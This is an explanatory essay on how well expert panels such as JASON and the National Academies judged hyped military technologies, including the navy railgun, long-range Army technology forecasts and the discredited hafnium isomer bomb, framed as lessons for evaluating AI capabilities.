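# How well expert technical reviews have judged hyped military technologies, and what transfers to AI

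## What is an expert technical review, and when is its verdict right?

An expert technical review is a written judgement by a group of experts on whether a technology can do what its backers claim. Governments have commissioned such reviews since the Second World War, mostly about weapons: the atomic bomb, the long-range missile, lasers and particle beams to shoot down missiles, a proposed bomb based on the metal hafnium, and several generations of missile defence. Many of the reviews dealt with hyped technologies, whose sponsors or alarmed observers claimed much more than anyone had demonstrated. Enough time has passed to compare most of the verdicts with what happened. The comparison is useful now because governments and AI companies are asking experts much the same question about AI models, such as whether a model can really help someone make a weapon or break into a well-defended network.

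Most of the record of expert technical reviews is American. The United States has kept several standing bodies to conduct them and publishes at least part of what they write.

### The reviewing bodies

JASON is a group of academic scientists who have advised the US government since 1960. *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) reports that the members all hold top-secret clearances, meet for six weeks every summer, and answer narrow technical questions for the government agencies that fund the work. They argue from equations and first principles, stay out of policy, and choose their own members. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, told JASON to admit three people who did not meet its criteria. JASON refused and lost the source of nearly half its budget, until another Pentagon office provided funding. The Pentagon dropped the group again in April 2019 (Aftergood,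 2019, *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*) but has since resumed paying it. A Pentagon notice from May 2026, copied by the contract tracker HigherGov in *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, puts the membership at about 70, roughly double Finkbeiner's count. HigherGov (2026) also lists a one-year order from that March worth up to $7.0 million.

The Defense Science Board did similar work but was less independent of the Pentagon, which chose its members. In January 2026 the War Department (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced the board's merger with a second panel to form the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board. Under the new board's *Charter* (2026), the department appoints up to 40 members, gives them written tasks and budgets about $7.1 million a year, close to what JASON costs. The members may see secret material but may not advise on individual purchases,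 such as whether to buy a particular weapon.

The National Academies are private bodies of scientists, engineers and doctors whose members elect new members. Federal agencies pay for most of their studies by contract. SamSearch, another procurement tracker, lists a planned five-year Energy Department agreement worth between $25 million and $100 million. Finkbeiner notes that the National Academy of Sciences prefers unclassified work and that its reports can take years. The American Physical Society (APS), the professional society of US physicists, sets up study groups on its own initiative, pays for them from its own funds and outside grants, and publishes the results. Its groups have usually worked from open sources, though the one that examined beam weapons in the 1980s saw secret data.

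Congress has also had two review bodies of its own. The Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995, wrote long public reports on technical questions and could use secret material. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is Congress's auditor. Its staff with security clearances read programme files and test results, and it publishes most of its findings. These tend to concern cost, schedule and test evidence more than physics.

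### Physics, engineering and the opponent

People who ask whether a weapon "works" may be asking whether physics allows it, whether anyone can build it, or whether it will do its mission against an opponent who reacts. A mission is the specific job the technology has to do, such as destroying a long-range missile as it climbs.

The firmest verdict a panel can give is that a technology is physically impossible, because money and time do not change it. In 2008 US intelligence officials asked JASON about high-frequency gravitational waves, which some people had proposed as a security threat. JASON answered that the proposed applications were "fundamentally wrong" and that there could be no threat (Federation of American Scientists, *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*).

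Engineering verdicts are less conclusive. When the US Army wanted an electric gun for its tanks, JASON found that such a gun could shoot farther and faster than ordinary artillery, but that shrinking it to fit a tank "would require too many miracles", in Finkbeiner's summary. A useful measure for such judgements is the requirement gap, the ratio of the performance a mission needs to the performance demonstrated so far. If a laser must be a hundred times brighter than the best one in existence, the gap is two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A gap does not prove that engineers will fail, but readers can check ten years later whether it has closed.

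Enthusiasts most easily skip the question about the opponent. During the Vietnam War, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara considered a physical barrier across the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route to the south. Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* reports that the physicist Richard Garwin, then a new member of JASON, listed more than 30 ways the North Vietnamese could defeat it. JASON instead proposed a network of sensors that would detect movement and call in air strikes. The group warned that the system was not ready, but McNamara approved it anyway. It failed on the trail, where the sensors were unreliable and the air force disliked taking targets from a computer operator. Then in early 1968 the same sensors helped US Marines hold their besieged base at Khe Sanh, and an officer later testified that casualties there would have been twice as high without them.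 A verdict on the sensors could therefore be judged right or wrong only if it named the mission.

Engineers rate how far along a technology is on a standard scale of technology readiness levels (TRLs), which NASA devised and the Pentagon later adopted. At level 1, someone has observed a basic principle. At level 2, someone has worked out an idea for using it, and at level 3, experiments support the critical part of that idea. Components work together in a laboratory at level 4 and in realistic surroundings at level 5. A prototype of the system works in realistic surroundings at level 6 and in the setting where it will be used at level 7. At level 8, the finished system has passed its tests, and at level 9, it has worked in real operations.

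The scale is useful, but it covers only part of the engineering question. The steps between levels are unequal, and a technology can stay at level 5 for a year or forever. No level before the last requires the technology to work against an enemy, so a missile interceptor can reach level 8 by hitting targets whose flight paths its own testers planned.

### Scoring a verdict

Comparing verdicts with outcomes needs a fixed set of marks.

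| | The capability arrived in the time stated | It did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers judged it real or near | Right yes | False alarm |
| Reviewers judged it unreal or distant | Miss | Right no |

Where the stated time has not run out, or where nobody has gathered evidence either way, the mark is "not yet known".

The table is simple but hard to fill in, because a verdict can help bring about the outcome that seems to confirm it. The Pentagon cancelled the army's electric gun programme on JASON's advice, and the army never fielded such a gun. JASON's verdict looks right, but the cancellation alone can't confirm it. Confirming it takes other evidence, such as whether a rival service or another country that carried on succeeded or stalled. In this case there is some, because the US Navy tried a similar gun for ships, which have far more room than a tank, and ran into serious trouble. A favourable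 review can also help bring about the success it predicts, by attracting money.

Time limits cause a different kind of error. Readers may remember "not within ten years" as "impossible", and wrongly count the verdict as a miss when the device arrives in year fifteen. But a time limit also makes a verdict easier to check. In 2012 JASON judged that one type of superconducting circuit was unlikely to beat ordinary chips on speed or energy "in the next decade", a claim anyone could check in 2022. If the panel had written "never", later events could have proved it wrong but could not have confirmed it.

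People mostly remember the weapons that failed expensively or changed the world, and a panel that correctly approved a modest improvement to a radar leaves little trace. Sponsors also choose what to send for review. One sponsor told Finkbeiner that giving JASON an unworkable technology is "like throwing raw meat to a lion", which suggests that agencies bring the group ideas they already doubt. Suppose that nine in ten of the proposals before a panel are hopeless. Members who reject everything without reading it will be right 90 per cent of the time, but they will also reject every proposal that would have worked, and one of those may be as important as the atomic bomb. The overall percentage of correct verdicts is therefore a poor measure of a panel's judgment, and correct approvals and misses need to be counted separately.

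Much of the record is also closed to the public. Finkbeiner put the classified share of JASON's studies at between half and three-quarters, while FAS estimates that about half are unclassified. The Defense Science Board's list of its publications, *DSB Reports*, has many entries like the one for a 2019 study of quantum technologies, where the public can read an executive summary but the full report requires a government access card. Outsiders can't tell whether the hidden verdicts are better or worse than the open ones. There is reason to suspect they differ, since panels on secret programmes examine work that small, closed groups have done without ordinary peer review. JASON's members guess that they have saved the government billions of dollars on things that would not have worked, but JASON does not formally track what became of its advice.

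Even a public summary can misstate a review's verdict. In 1989 JASON reviewed Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for a swarm of small satellites that would ram enemy missiles. Pentagon officials released a summary stating that the group had "endorsed the concept", which a reader would have scored as a favourable verdict. But according to Palladium, JASON members, including the chairman, then told journalists that the Pentagon was overstating their support, that some missiles would get through and that countermeasures would be cheap.

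### Why sponsors' claims run high

The navy's railgun shows the challenge reviewers face. A railgun sends a huge current along one metal rail, across the back of the projectile and down a second rail, and the current's magnetic field launches the projectile without gunpowder. The military news site Task & Purpose gives a top speed of 5,600 miles per hour, more than seven times the speed of sound, and describes a 32-megajoule weapon. Thirty-two megajoules is about the kinetic energy of a ten-kilogram object at that speed.

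In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, Lin (2026) collects the promises made for the US Navy's railgun. An official at the Office of Naval Research spoke of a "revolutionary leap", and a former vice president of BAE Systems, which built a prototype, expected it to "revolutionize naval warfare". Its projected range was over 200 nautical miles. The navy cancelled the programme in 2021 after fifteen years and about $500 million. Heat wore out the barrels quickly, the gun fired slowly, and ships lacked the electrical power to run it. Firing ten shots a minute at 32 megajoules each takes more than five megawatts, before any losses. The physics was sound, which fits Lin's remark that physics is rarely the obstacle and that engineering practice or economics more often is.

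Everyone Lin quotes in praise of the railgun worked for the navy or BAE. He explains such claims first through psychology. Planners under pressure settle for a good-enough answer instead of weighing every trade-off. They commit the planning fallacy by estimating time and cost from the best case and ignoring how similar projects went. They judge by the evidence in front of them, so they give a lot of weight to a successful test intercept and none to the decoys that nobody tested. Motivated reasoning makes this worse, because people accept welcome news if they can believe it but accept unwelcome news only if they must.

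The cultural part of Lin's account is specific to the US military. Its officers learned from the Second World War that radar and the atomic bomb win wars, and their "can-do" ethos leads them to see doubt as a failure of spirit. Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, argued that missile defence was so desirable that "we can and will find solutions to any problems". The army's Future Combat Systems, a plan to link vehicles, drones and sensors into one network, cost at least $19 billion before it was cancelled, and a RAND study found a belief among its managers that they had to stay positive to keep people motivated.

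People in organisations also have self-interested reasons to play down problems. A programme manager whose project loses its funding never gets to prove its worth, and the services compete for the same budget, so admitting problems puts funding at risk. Lin uses the term "strategic misrepresentation" for forecasts that people deliberately distort to win approval. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a manager is doing this or sincerely believes the forecast, and the effect on the budget may be the same.

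The organisational cause seems the best supported of these, if only because it can be shown without knowing what anyone was thinking. Lin illustrates the psychological causes mostly with invented examples, and he does not show which of them affected the railgun programme. He also picked technologies that had disappointed, so his cases cannot be used to estimate how often sponsors' claims turn out to be fair. They do support using reviewers with no obligations to the programme, which is why Lin recommends independent technical reviews.

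He called the railgun's difficulties "insurmountable", which may prove too strong. Japan has fired a railgun from a ship and hit a target vessel, as Forces News' *Furious firepower* reports. In December 2025 President Trump announced a new class of battleships, each meant to carry a railgun. The US Navy has taken its own prototype out of storage for new firings, though heise's *U.S. Navy resumes electromagnetic railgun tests* reports that the institutions involved would not say whether the programme will restart. The battleships are also in doubt. *Did The Blue Wave Just Sink Trump's Battleship?* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) describes opposition from both parties that was growing even before the November elections. For the railgun as a working naval weapon, the mark is "not yet known", because hitting a ship does not show that a barrel will last or that a warship can power rapid fire.

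Lin does not think sponsors are simply wrong about technology. He accepts Amara's Law, futurist Roy Amara's saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Early forecasts focus on the obvious uses, some of which fail. The larger effects come later and indirectly, after users have fixed the faults and found other uses. Electricity, for example, had hardly any effect on war as a way to electrocute enemy troops, but it had an enormous effect through radio, radar and guided weapons.

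His main example is GPS, the satellite navigation system. In 1977 GAO criticised the proposal because its future users had not formally established that they needed it. At the start of the 1991 Gulf War, a portable receiver still weighed eight kilograms and was awkward to use. Now nearly every vehicle and weapon that moves has GPS, and the US military worries about depending on it too much. Stories like this should be discounted somewhat because, as Lin admits, people hear little about the inventions that were never worth the trouble. But the case does show a weakness in GAO's test, since the services could hardly have filed a requirement in 1977 for uses that nobody had yet thought of.

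## How accurate are long-range technology forecasts when someone counts?

Lin's hand-picked cases cannot show how often forecasts of military technology come true. That requires gathering many old forecasts without first looking at the outcomes, then checking each one. Few researchers have done this for forecasts of more than ten years. The accuracy rates they found range from 14 to 76 per cent, and much of the difference comes from their scoring rules.

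### Eighty-one forecasts about 2020

The figure of 76 per cent comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti, two leaders of the US Army Research Laboratory. They searched for works from 1990 to 2000 that described war in 2020, and kept five that were specific enough to check: an article in *US News & World Report*, a think-tank report, the findings of an Army planning project, a book by the defence scholar Michael O'Hanlon, and a 1991 adventure novel by Ralph Peters, then an Army intelligence officer. They drew from these works 81 statements about ground warfare, such as "A mortar round will be precision guided". O'Hanlon's book contributed to 33 of the statements and the novel to 12.

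Ten senior Army scientists then judged whether each technology existed. They skipped fields they did not know, so each forecast had between four and ten assessors. They made 637 assessments in all. A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a finished and tested system (TRL 8). A system on sale or in experimental use also qualified. Kott and Perconti did not require TRL 9, which means use in real operations, because that depends on whether a war breaks out.

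Assessors could give a forecast partial credit, and they sometimes disagreed. For example, most gave full credit to the forecast that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, but one gave it none. Kott and Perconti settled disagreements by taking the prevailing view and giving more weight to those who knew the field best.

The average mark was 0.76. The 38 forecasts about information technologies averaged 0.87, much higher than the 0.65 for the 43 about physical technologies. A gap this wide would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.004 if half marks count as correct, 0.035 if they do not). Among information technologies, sensing scored 0.95, cyber and electronic warfare 0.94, and command and control 0.81. Among physical technologies, weapons that strike targets out of sight scored 0.75, protection 0.67, vehicles and aircraft 0.66, and weapons aimed at targets in plain view 0.50.

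The 0.76 figure does not measure the accuracy of expert reviewers, because none of the five sources was a panel's answer to whether a disputed weapon would work. Only four of the 81 statements, all of them O'Hanlon's, predict that something will not be available or possible, a prediction that panels reviewing hyped technologies often have to make.

Kott and Perconti also deleted the forecasters' caveats, so a statement that a technology might be available by 2020 if certain research went well became a forecast that it would be. This makes a cautious author look rash if the technology fails to appear, and gives the author full credit for a guess if it does. Some of the statements also needed little foresight, such as "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield", which few people in the late 1990s would have disputed.

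The assessors all worked for the Army and were grading forecasts about their own field. They had to rely on public sources even where they had better information, and to guess what some of the vaguer forecasts meant. They also finished before 2020, which if anything made the forecasts look less accurate. Kott and Perconti consider it a more serious limitation that they did not count misses, meaning technologies that arrived although nobody on their list had forecast them.

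### What counts as right

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features of a forecast and found that only its method and its time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The work came from a project for the Pentagon by the Tauri Group, an analysis firm later called Bryce. Kott and Perconti report that 38 to 39 per cent of the project's forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer ones. A forecast succeeded if its date was wrong by no more than 30 per cent of the time horizon, so an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

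Under the 30 per cent rule, a forecast fails if the technology arrives too early. One forecast in Kott and Perconti's list, made in 1996, was that drones would do a range of jobs in 2020, including delivering weapons. To pass, that would have to start between about 2013 and 2027. But Lyons, Chait and Willcox noted in *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21* (2008) that some drones already carried weapons in 2008. Kott and Perconti's rule accepts anything that existed by 2020, so the forecast passes.

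In the National Academies' *STAR 21* (1992), eight groups of experts forecast what technology would be available in 10 to 15 years, so that the Army could build it into its systems by 2020. A separate panel looked about 30 years ahead. In 2008 the Army's chief scientist wanted to know how accurate the forecasts had been, and Lyons and colleagues, at the National Defense University, asked senior scientists in the Army's laboratories. The scientists gave the forecasts a C overall and judged about a quarter of the 104 topics "about right".

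The panel's score depends heavily on the scoring rule. The full lists contain 28 topics that the panel got about right, 6 where progress was faster than it expected, 27 where progress was slower, 23 that it got wrong and 22 that it missed altogether. (These add up to 106, but at least one topic, neural networks, is in two lists.)

| What counts as right | Score |
|---|---|
| Only "about right", with missed topics as failures | 28 of 106 (26%) |
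| Only "about right", ignoring missed topics | 28 of 84 (33%) |
| Faster progress than expected also counts | 34 of 84 (40%) |
| Slower progress earns half marks | 47.5 of 84 (57%) |
| Slower progress earns full marks | 61 of 84 (73%) |

The last rule is too generous, because the Army had abandoned some of the slow technologies. But it is close to a measure Kott and Perconti also used, which gave credit to any forecast that pointed to a promising and active field of research. Their own forecasters scored 89 per cent by that measure. A reader can learn little about a panel from a score such as "73 per cent right" or "26 per cent right" without knowing the scoring rule.

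A forecast's score can also depend on when it is marked. In 2008 the Army's scientists marked STAR 21 wrong on neural networks, which had "not taken hold, at least not in the Army", and on RISC, a simplified processor design that they said "came and went". Neural networks are now the basis of modern AI, and nearly every phone runs on a RISC processor.

Scoring rules do not explain the whole gap between 14 and 76 per cent. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same 30 per cent rule to 435 forecasts from 16 documents, most of them published between 1964 and 1983. Mullins had worked on the earlier studies and this time included subjects such as population and the economy. About 35 per cent of all the forecasts succeeded, as did 37 per cent of those about technology. The time horizon made almost no difference. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded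 36 per cent of the time, more than twice the rate Fye and colleagues found for their long-range group.

The choice of documents probably accounts for much of that disagreement. Fye and colleagues dropped forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, but such forecasts made up most of Mullins's sample. The rule may also make very long forecasts look more accurate than they are, because the permitted error grows with the horizon. A 30-year forecast can be nine years early or late and still count as a success.

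Both projects also had to leave many forecasts unchecked. Mullins verified 435 of the 761 forecasts that were specific enough to assess. A larger Tauri Group study from 2012 verified 1,055 of 2,092, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Forecasts may be easier to verify when the predicted event happened and left a record, which would make the published success rates too high.

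### Do experts do worse than trend lines?

In Mullins's results, forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 48 per cent of the time, and forecasts that came from asking experts succeeded 16 per cent of the time. Nearly all of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single RAND report of 1964, so the results can't show whether the low rate comes from asking experts or from the peculiarities of that report. Some of the report's predictions are hard to interpret. One was that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had appeared in 1942.

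Fye and colleagues found that, in their sample, expert methods produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened, whether or not on time, while quantitative methods were best at predicting the date. They concluded that experts are better at judging whether something will happen than when. This is mildly encouraging for technical reviews, which usually start with whether a weapon can work at all. But the experts may have chosen easier events to forecast, which weakens the evidence.

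### Why information technologies are easier to forecast

Other researchers have found a similar gap between information and physical technologies. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. A panel later judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, according to *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002). About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than about 50 per cent in every other field. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data.

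Albright's explanation is that computing and communications were already getting better and cheaper at a steady rate by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. Weapons also follow trends, but slower ones. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, calculated how much kinetic energy a weapon can send at a target in a given time, relative to the weapon's total mass, for everything from archers to tanks. This measure has doubled about every 15 years since the 1830s, while Kott notes that performance measures of computer chips have doubled about every two years.

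In the 24 years from 1996 to 2020, something that doubles every 15 years improves about threefold, and something that doubles every two years improves about 4,000-fold. If a forecast of a new use for computers underestimates the performance it needs by a factor of ten, the faster rate would close the gap in about seven years. For a gun, the slower rate would take about 50. These rates can only be part of the explanation, because energy per kilogram doesn't measure whether a gun barrel will survive or a soldier will trust the machine.

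The lowest score in Kott and Perconti's study, 0.50 for weapons aimed at targets in plain view, is also partly due to forecasts that contradicted each other. Four of the category's nine statements form two opposing pairs. Peters and the magazine article forecast aircraft with lasers that could destroy other aircraft, while O'Hanlon forecast no laser weapons on any ground or air platform. Peters and O'Hanlon disagreed in the same way about electromagnetic guns. At most one forecast in each pair could be entirely true, so the category could hardly have scored above 0.78 even if every other forecast had been correct.

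The advantage of information technologies also disappears when someone counts the developments that forecasters missed. STAR 21 correctly forecast faster computers and networks on the battlefield, but it did not foresee the World Wide Web, the spread of wireless communication or the problem of keeping military networks secure. Lyons and colleagues marked 37 topics as most important to the Army. The panel had missed 12 of these and got 9 about right. The list of misses is somewhat too long because the graders had not reviewed separate volumes in which the panel discussed GPS and very small drones. Even so, forecasters seem to be good at naming information technologies that will arrive, but they seem to overlook many that will matter. Kott and Perconti's method could not detect these omissions.

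In *Forecasting Science and Technology for the Department of Defense*, Lyons, Chait and Valdes (2009) blamed inaccurate forecasts on, among other things, committee members who push their own specialities and studies that cover too many fields at once. They also thought that some disruptive changes cannot be anticipated. The Air Force's equivalent study did include the internet, wireless networks and handheld GPS receivers, but it had the advantage of appearing in 1995, three years after STAR 21, when the first web browsers were already in public use.

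### From an average to one contested weapon

An average success rate is a useful starting point for a planner who has a list of 50 promised technologies and no time to study them. The planner should expect many to be late and trust the dates for sensors more than the dates for guns, though even this requires some care. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in these same studies for a grant-making foundation and found it "difficult to learn much of value" from them. The old forecasts rarely came with probabilities, and having half of one's predictions come true is a good result for someone who was 50 per cent sure of them but a terrible one for someone who was 90 per cent sure. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. About 45 per cent came true, which an analysis for Open Philanthropy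 described as extreme overconfidence if they meant that they expected 90 to 95 per cent to come true.

Muehlhauser's other main complaint is that forecasts are usually scored without a baseline. Someone can score 100 per cent by forecasting only what everybody expects. To show that experts added anything, a researcher would need to know how well ordinary educated people, or a simple extrapolation of the existing trend, would have done on the same questions.

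Kott is more optimistic, and argues that in the 1990s the Army should have predicted that the technology for Future Combat Systems was decades away. That may be true, but planners could not have learned it from the average scores. Forecasts about vehicles and aircraft scored 0.66 in Kott and Perconti's study, so a planner who relied on that figure alone would have supported the programme.

The electromagnetic gun shows the problem most clearly. Peters forecast that an aerial gunship would carry one, and O'Hanlon forecast that no ground or air platform would. The two forecasts cannot both be true, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. If a reader gives each forecast the 65 per cent average for physical technologies, they add up to 130 per cent. Using the 50 per cent average for the gun's own category avoids this contradiction, but gives no reason to believe one forecast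 over the other.

Choosing between them requires knowledge of the gun, which the Army scientists who graded STAR 21 had. They reported in 2008 that the rotating generator for its power pulses was too big for a combat vehicle, and that the bands holding the generator together needed to be 1.5 to 2 times stronger. They thought the gun was still about 20 years away, though an artillery version might enter service by 2025 if a demonstration went well. No artillery version entered service by then, so even specialists who could identify the weak part and say how much stronger it had to be were too hopeful about the date.

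## What happened when a claimed weapon rested on one disputed result?

The hafnium bomb had a much weaker basis than the electromagnetic gun, where specialists agreed on the physics and worried about the size of a generator. DARPA funded work on this proposed explosive in the early 2000s, although only one team and its associates had reported the effect the bomb depended on. They reported a few per cent more gamma rays than usual from less than a millionth of a gram of metal. Several expert panels examined the idea. Most considered whether the effect was real, but DARPA asked one panel only how to manufacture the metal.

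### The energy in the nucleus

A nucleus with extra energy usually sheds it as gamma rays in a tiny fraction of a second. A nuclear isomer is a nucleus that keeps its extra energy for much longer. The isomer hafnium-178m2 has about 2.45 million electronvolts (MeV) more energy than ordinary hafnium-178. To lose that energy, the nucleus has to change its spin much more than a single gamma ray normally allows. It therefore decays slowly, with a half-life of 31 years, as Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (2004) explains.

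One MeV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules, so each nucleus stores about 3.9 × 10⁻¹³ joules. A gram of the isomer contains 3.4 × 10²¹ nuclei and stores about 1.3 billion joules, roughly as much as 0.3 tonnes of TNT. The isomer therefore stores about 300,000 times as much energy per gram as TNT, but much less than uranium or plutonium.

DARPA's programme manager, Martin Stickley, illustrated the promise with a slide of a hafnium hand grenade five inches across. The journalist Weinberger (2004), in *Scary Things Come in Small Packages*, gives its stated yield as two kilotons, about a seventh of the Hiroshima bomb's. That yield would require 6.3 kilograms of pure isomer, with every nucleus releasing its energy at once. The physicist Zimmerman, in *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb*, remembers an official briefing about a five-pound version, which could have yielded at most 0.7 kilotons. The 6.3 kilograms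 of isomer would also give off about six kilowatts through natural decay, mostly as gamma rays, while a soldier carried the grenade.

### A dental X-ray machine

Carl Collins, a physicist at the University of Texas at Dallas, wanted to release the energy on demand. He planned to use an X-ray to lift the nucleus to a slightly higher state, from which it could fall quickly to its lowest state. Physicists accept that this works for an isomer of tantalum, which Collins studied in the 1980s, but that isomer takes 2.8 MeV to trigger and stores only 0.075 MeV. Reagan's missile defence programme, which also paid for the disputed X-ray laser, had funded Collins in the hope that his work would lead to a gamma-ray laser.

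In January 1999 Collins and twelve colleagues reported in *Physical Review Letters* that they had triggered hafnium with a dental X-ray machine. According to the paper's text, which Veneer Magazine has reposted, they compared the sample's gamma rays with the beam on and off and found that the count at 495 thousand electronvolts rose by 4 per cent, with an uncertainty of 2 per cent. Chance alone produces a rise that large, two standard deviations, about once in 40 measurements. The experimenters had physical reasons for watching that energy, but Zimmerman saw almost as many gamma-ray lines weaken as strengthen and thought the differences looked mostly like noise.

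The size of the effect troubled nuclear physicists more than the statistics did. Collins's team had used the extra gamma rays to calculate a cross-section, a measure of how readily a nucleus absorbs an X-ray. Within weeks, three sets of critics told the journal that this cross-section was about a million times larger than nuclear theory allowed. Collins's paper cited a conventional calculation in which a 1 per cent rise would need about four trillion watts of X-rays per square centimetre, whereas the dental machine had delivered nine thousandths of a watt. The critics left open the possibility that the atom's electrons might somehow pass energy from the X-rays to the nucleus.

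### What JASON and the Institute for Defense Analyses were asked

Zimmerman was then chief scientist of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He doubted the claim, but he remembered that an admiral had turned Enrico Fermi away in 1939 when Fermi asked the navy to fund research on uranium explosives. To avoid a similar mistake, Zimmerman asked JASON whether Collins had shown faster decay, what the mechanism was, and whether it agreed with known physics. He also asked whether anyone was likely, within 20 years, to produce useful amounts of the isomer or find a way to release its energy nearly all at once.

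JASON answered every question unfavourably. The panel called the experiment "inconclusive, at best" and recommended a definitive test at a synchrotron, a large accelerator that produces intense X-rays. It also said that even if Collins were right, gamma rays from natural decay would set off parts of the charge too early, and the hafnium would fly apart before most of it had released its energy. Steven Koonin, who led the review, added that the shielding needed to protect the bomb's handlers would defeat the purpose of a small bomb.

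JASON's procedure was open to criticism. Weinberger reports that the review lasted one day and that Collins never spoke to the group, though Physics Today records that two of his co-authors briefed it. The official who commissioned the review was already sceptical. In 2002, however, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that the Pentagon funds, read hundreds of papers, including Collins's, and concluded that the 1999 paper "was flawed and should not have passed peer review". IDA was studying the broader question of extracting energy from isomers, and favoured continuing basic research without pushing it towards weapons. The longer review thus agreed with JASON about the experiment, where the discrepancy, six orders of magnitude, was large enough to find quickly.

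### Repeating the experiment with far more X-rays

John Becker of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory took up JASON's suggestion and assembled a team from Livermore, Los Alamos and Argonne. The team used Argonne's Advanced Photon Source, whose X-rays were about 100,000 times more intense than those in the dental experiment, because an exact repeat would probably have produced another doubtful rise of a few per cent. If the effect grew in proportion to the intensity, a 4 per cent rise would become a 4,000-fold one, too large to mistake for noise. In 2001 the team reported no change in the decay rate.

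Collins replied that the true trigger energy was below 20 keV, and that aluminium in the Argonne target had blocked those X-rays. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the 1999 paper, in which Collins's team estimated the trigger energy at 40 keV, give or take 20, and set the lower limit at 20 because the dental machine's spectrum cut off there. But the objection was specific enough to test. In *Search for X-ray-induced Decay of the 31-year Isomer of 178Hf*, Ahmad, Banar and colleagues describe putting thin layers of hafnium on beryllium, which lets low-energy X-rays through. They exposed the target for 11 seconds at a time, then moved the beam away and counted gamma rays for two 11-second periods. Again they found no effect.

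The results set upper limits on the size of any real effect. *Testing the Physics of Nuclear Isomers* (Hazi, 2006) puts these limits more than 100,000 times below Collins's cross-section in the relevant energy regions. The Argonne summary, *Search for X-Ray Induced Decay of the 31-y Isomer of 178Hf* (Ahmad, Gemmell and colleagues), gives a slightly more cautious figure of 10,000 to 100,000 times. It covers both an immediate release of energy and one delayed by a lower isomer state with a four-second half-life.

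Collins then objected that the new target contained too little isomer. This objection is weak, because a cross-section is a probability per nucleus and the calculated limit already accounts for sample size. Collins also had his own evidence from SPring-8, a Japanese synchrotron, where his team reported a four-standard-deviation rise at an X-ray energy just above 9.56 keV. He attributed the rise to the atom's electrons, but the Moscow theorist Evgenii Tkalya calculated that the proposed mechanism was many orders of magnitude too weak.

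Two of Collins's original co-authors also failed to find the effect when they worked with other people. James Carroll, a former student of Collins, got only null results. Hill Roberts searched at Brookhaven National Laboratory and, according to Ahmad and colleagues, saw nothing above one ten-thousandth of the 1999 cross-section. These results are hard to attribute to the hostility or inexperience that Collins blamed for the Argonne results.

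### A panel on how to make it

By the end of 2002, JASON, IDA and both Argonne experiments had gone against the claim. DARPA then set up the 12-member Hafnium Isomer Production Panel to find the best way to make the isomer in quantity. Experimenters had been extracting millionths of a gram from used accelerator parts. A weapon would need kilograms, which producers would have to separate from ordinary hafnium-178. The difference in mass between the isomer and ordinary hafnium-178 is less than a thousandth of the difference between the two main isotopes of uranium.

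The Pentagon first estimated that the isomer would cost more than $1 billion a gram. Patrick McDaniel, who also co-wrote the 1999 paper, thought $1 million a gram was possible, but some panel members expected the factories to cost another $30 billion to $50 billion. At McDaniel's price, the isomer for one two-kiloton grenade would cost $6.3 billion.

For the bomb to work, X-rays had to trigger the isomer, the energy release had to spread through the charge, and somebody had to make the material. The bomb's chance of working could be no higher than the chance of the least likely of these. If there were a one in a million chance that triggering was real, the bomb would have at most a one in a million chance of working, even with a perfect production method. The panel could therefore have done its assigned work on production without error and still not learned whether the programme made sense.

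One panel member, the accelerator physicist William Herrmannsfeldt, discovered the earlier reviews by typing "hafnium" into Google. Collins was to address the panel's first meeting in May 2003, and Herrmannsfeldt begged its chairman, Ehsan Khan, to invite someone from the Argonne team too. Khan refused, saying it would be too disruptive. That August, five of the panel's 12 members and ten outside experts wrote to Khan and Stickley asking for an independent review of triggering before any more work on applications, but they did not get one.

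Herrmannsfeldt also calculated the energy balance assuming Collins's latest figures were correct. Collins's data suggested that about one in 600 of the X-rays that knocked an inner electron out of a hafnium atom would also trigger the nucleus. Even on generous assumptions, releasing 2.45 MeV would then take 16 MeV of X-rays. The 1999 paper had claimed an energy gain of about 60, but it compared the energy released with only the X-ray that triggered the release, leaving out those that electrons absorbed. In Hartouni (2008), *An Assessment of Nuclear Isomers as an Energy Storage Medium*, the gain is at most about 0.1 with Collins's original cross-section, and about a millionth with the limit from Argonne. Both figures exclude the energy lost in producing the X-rays.

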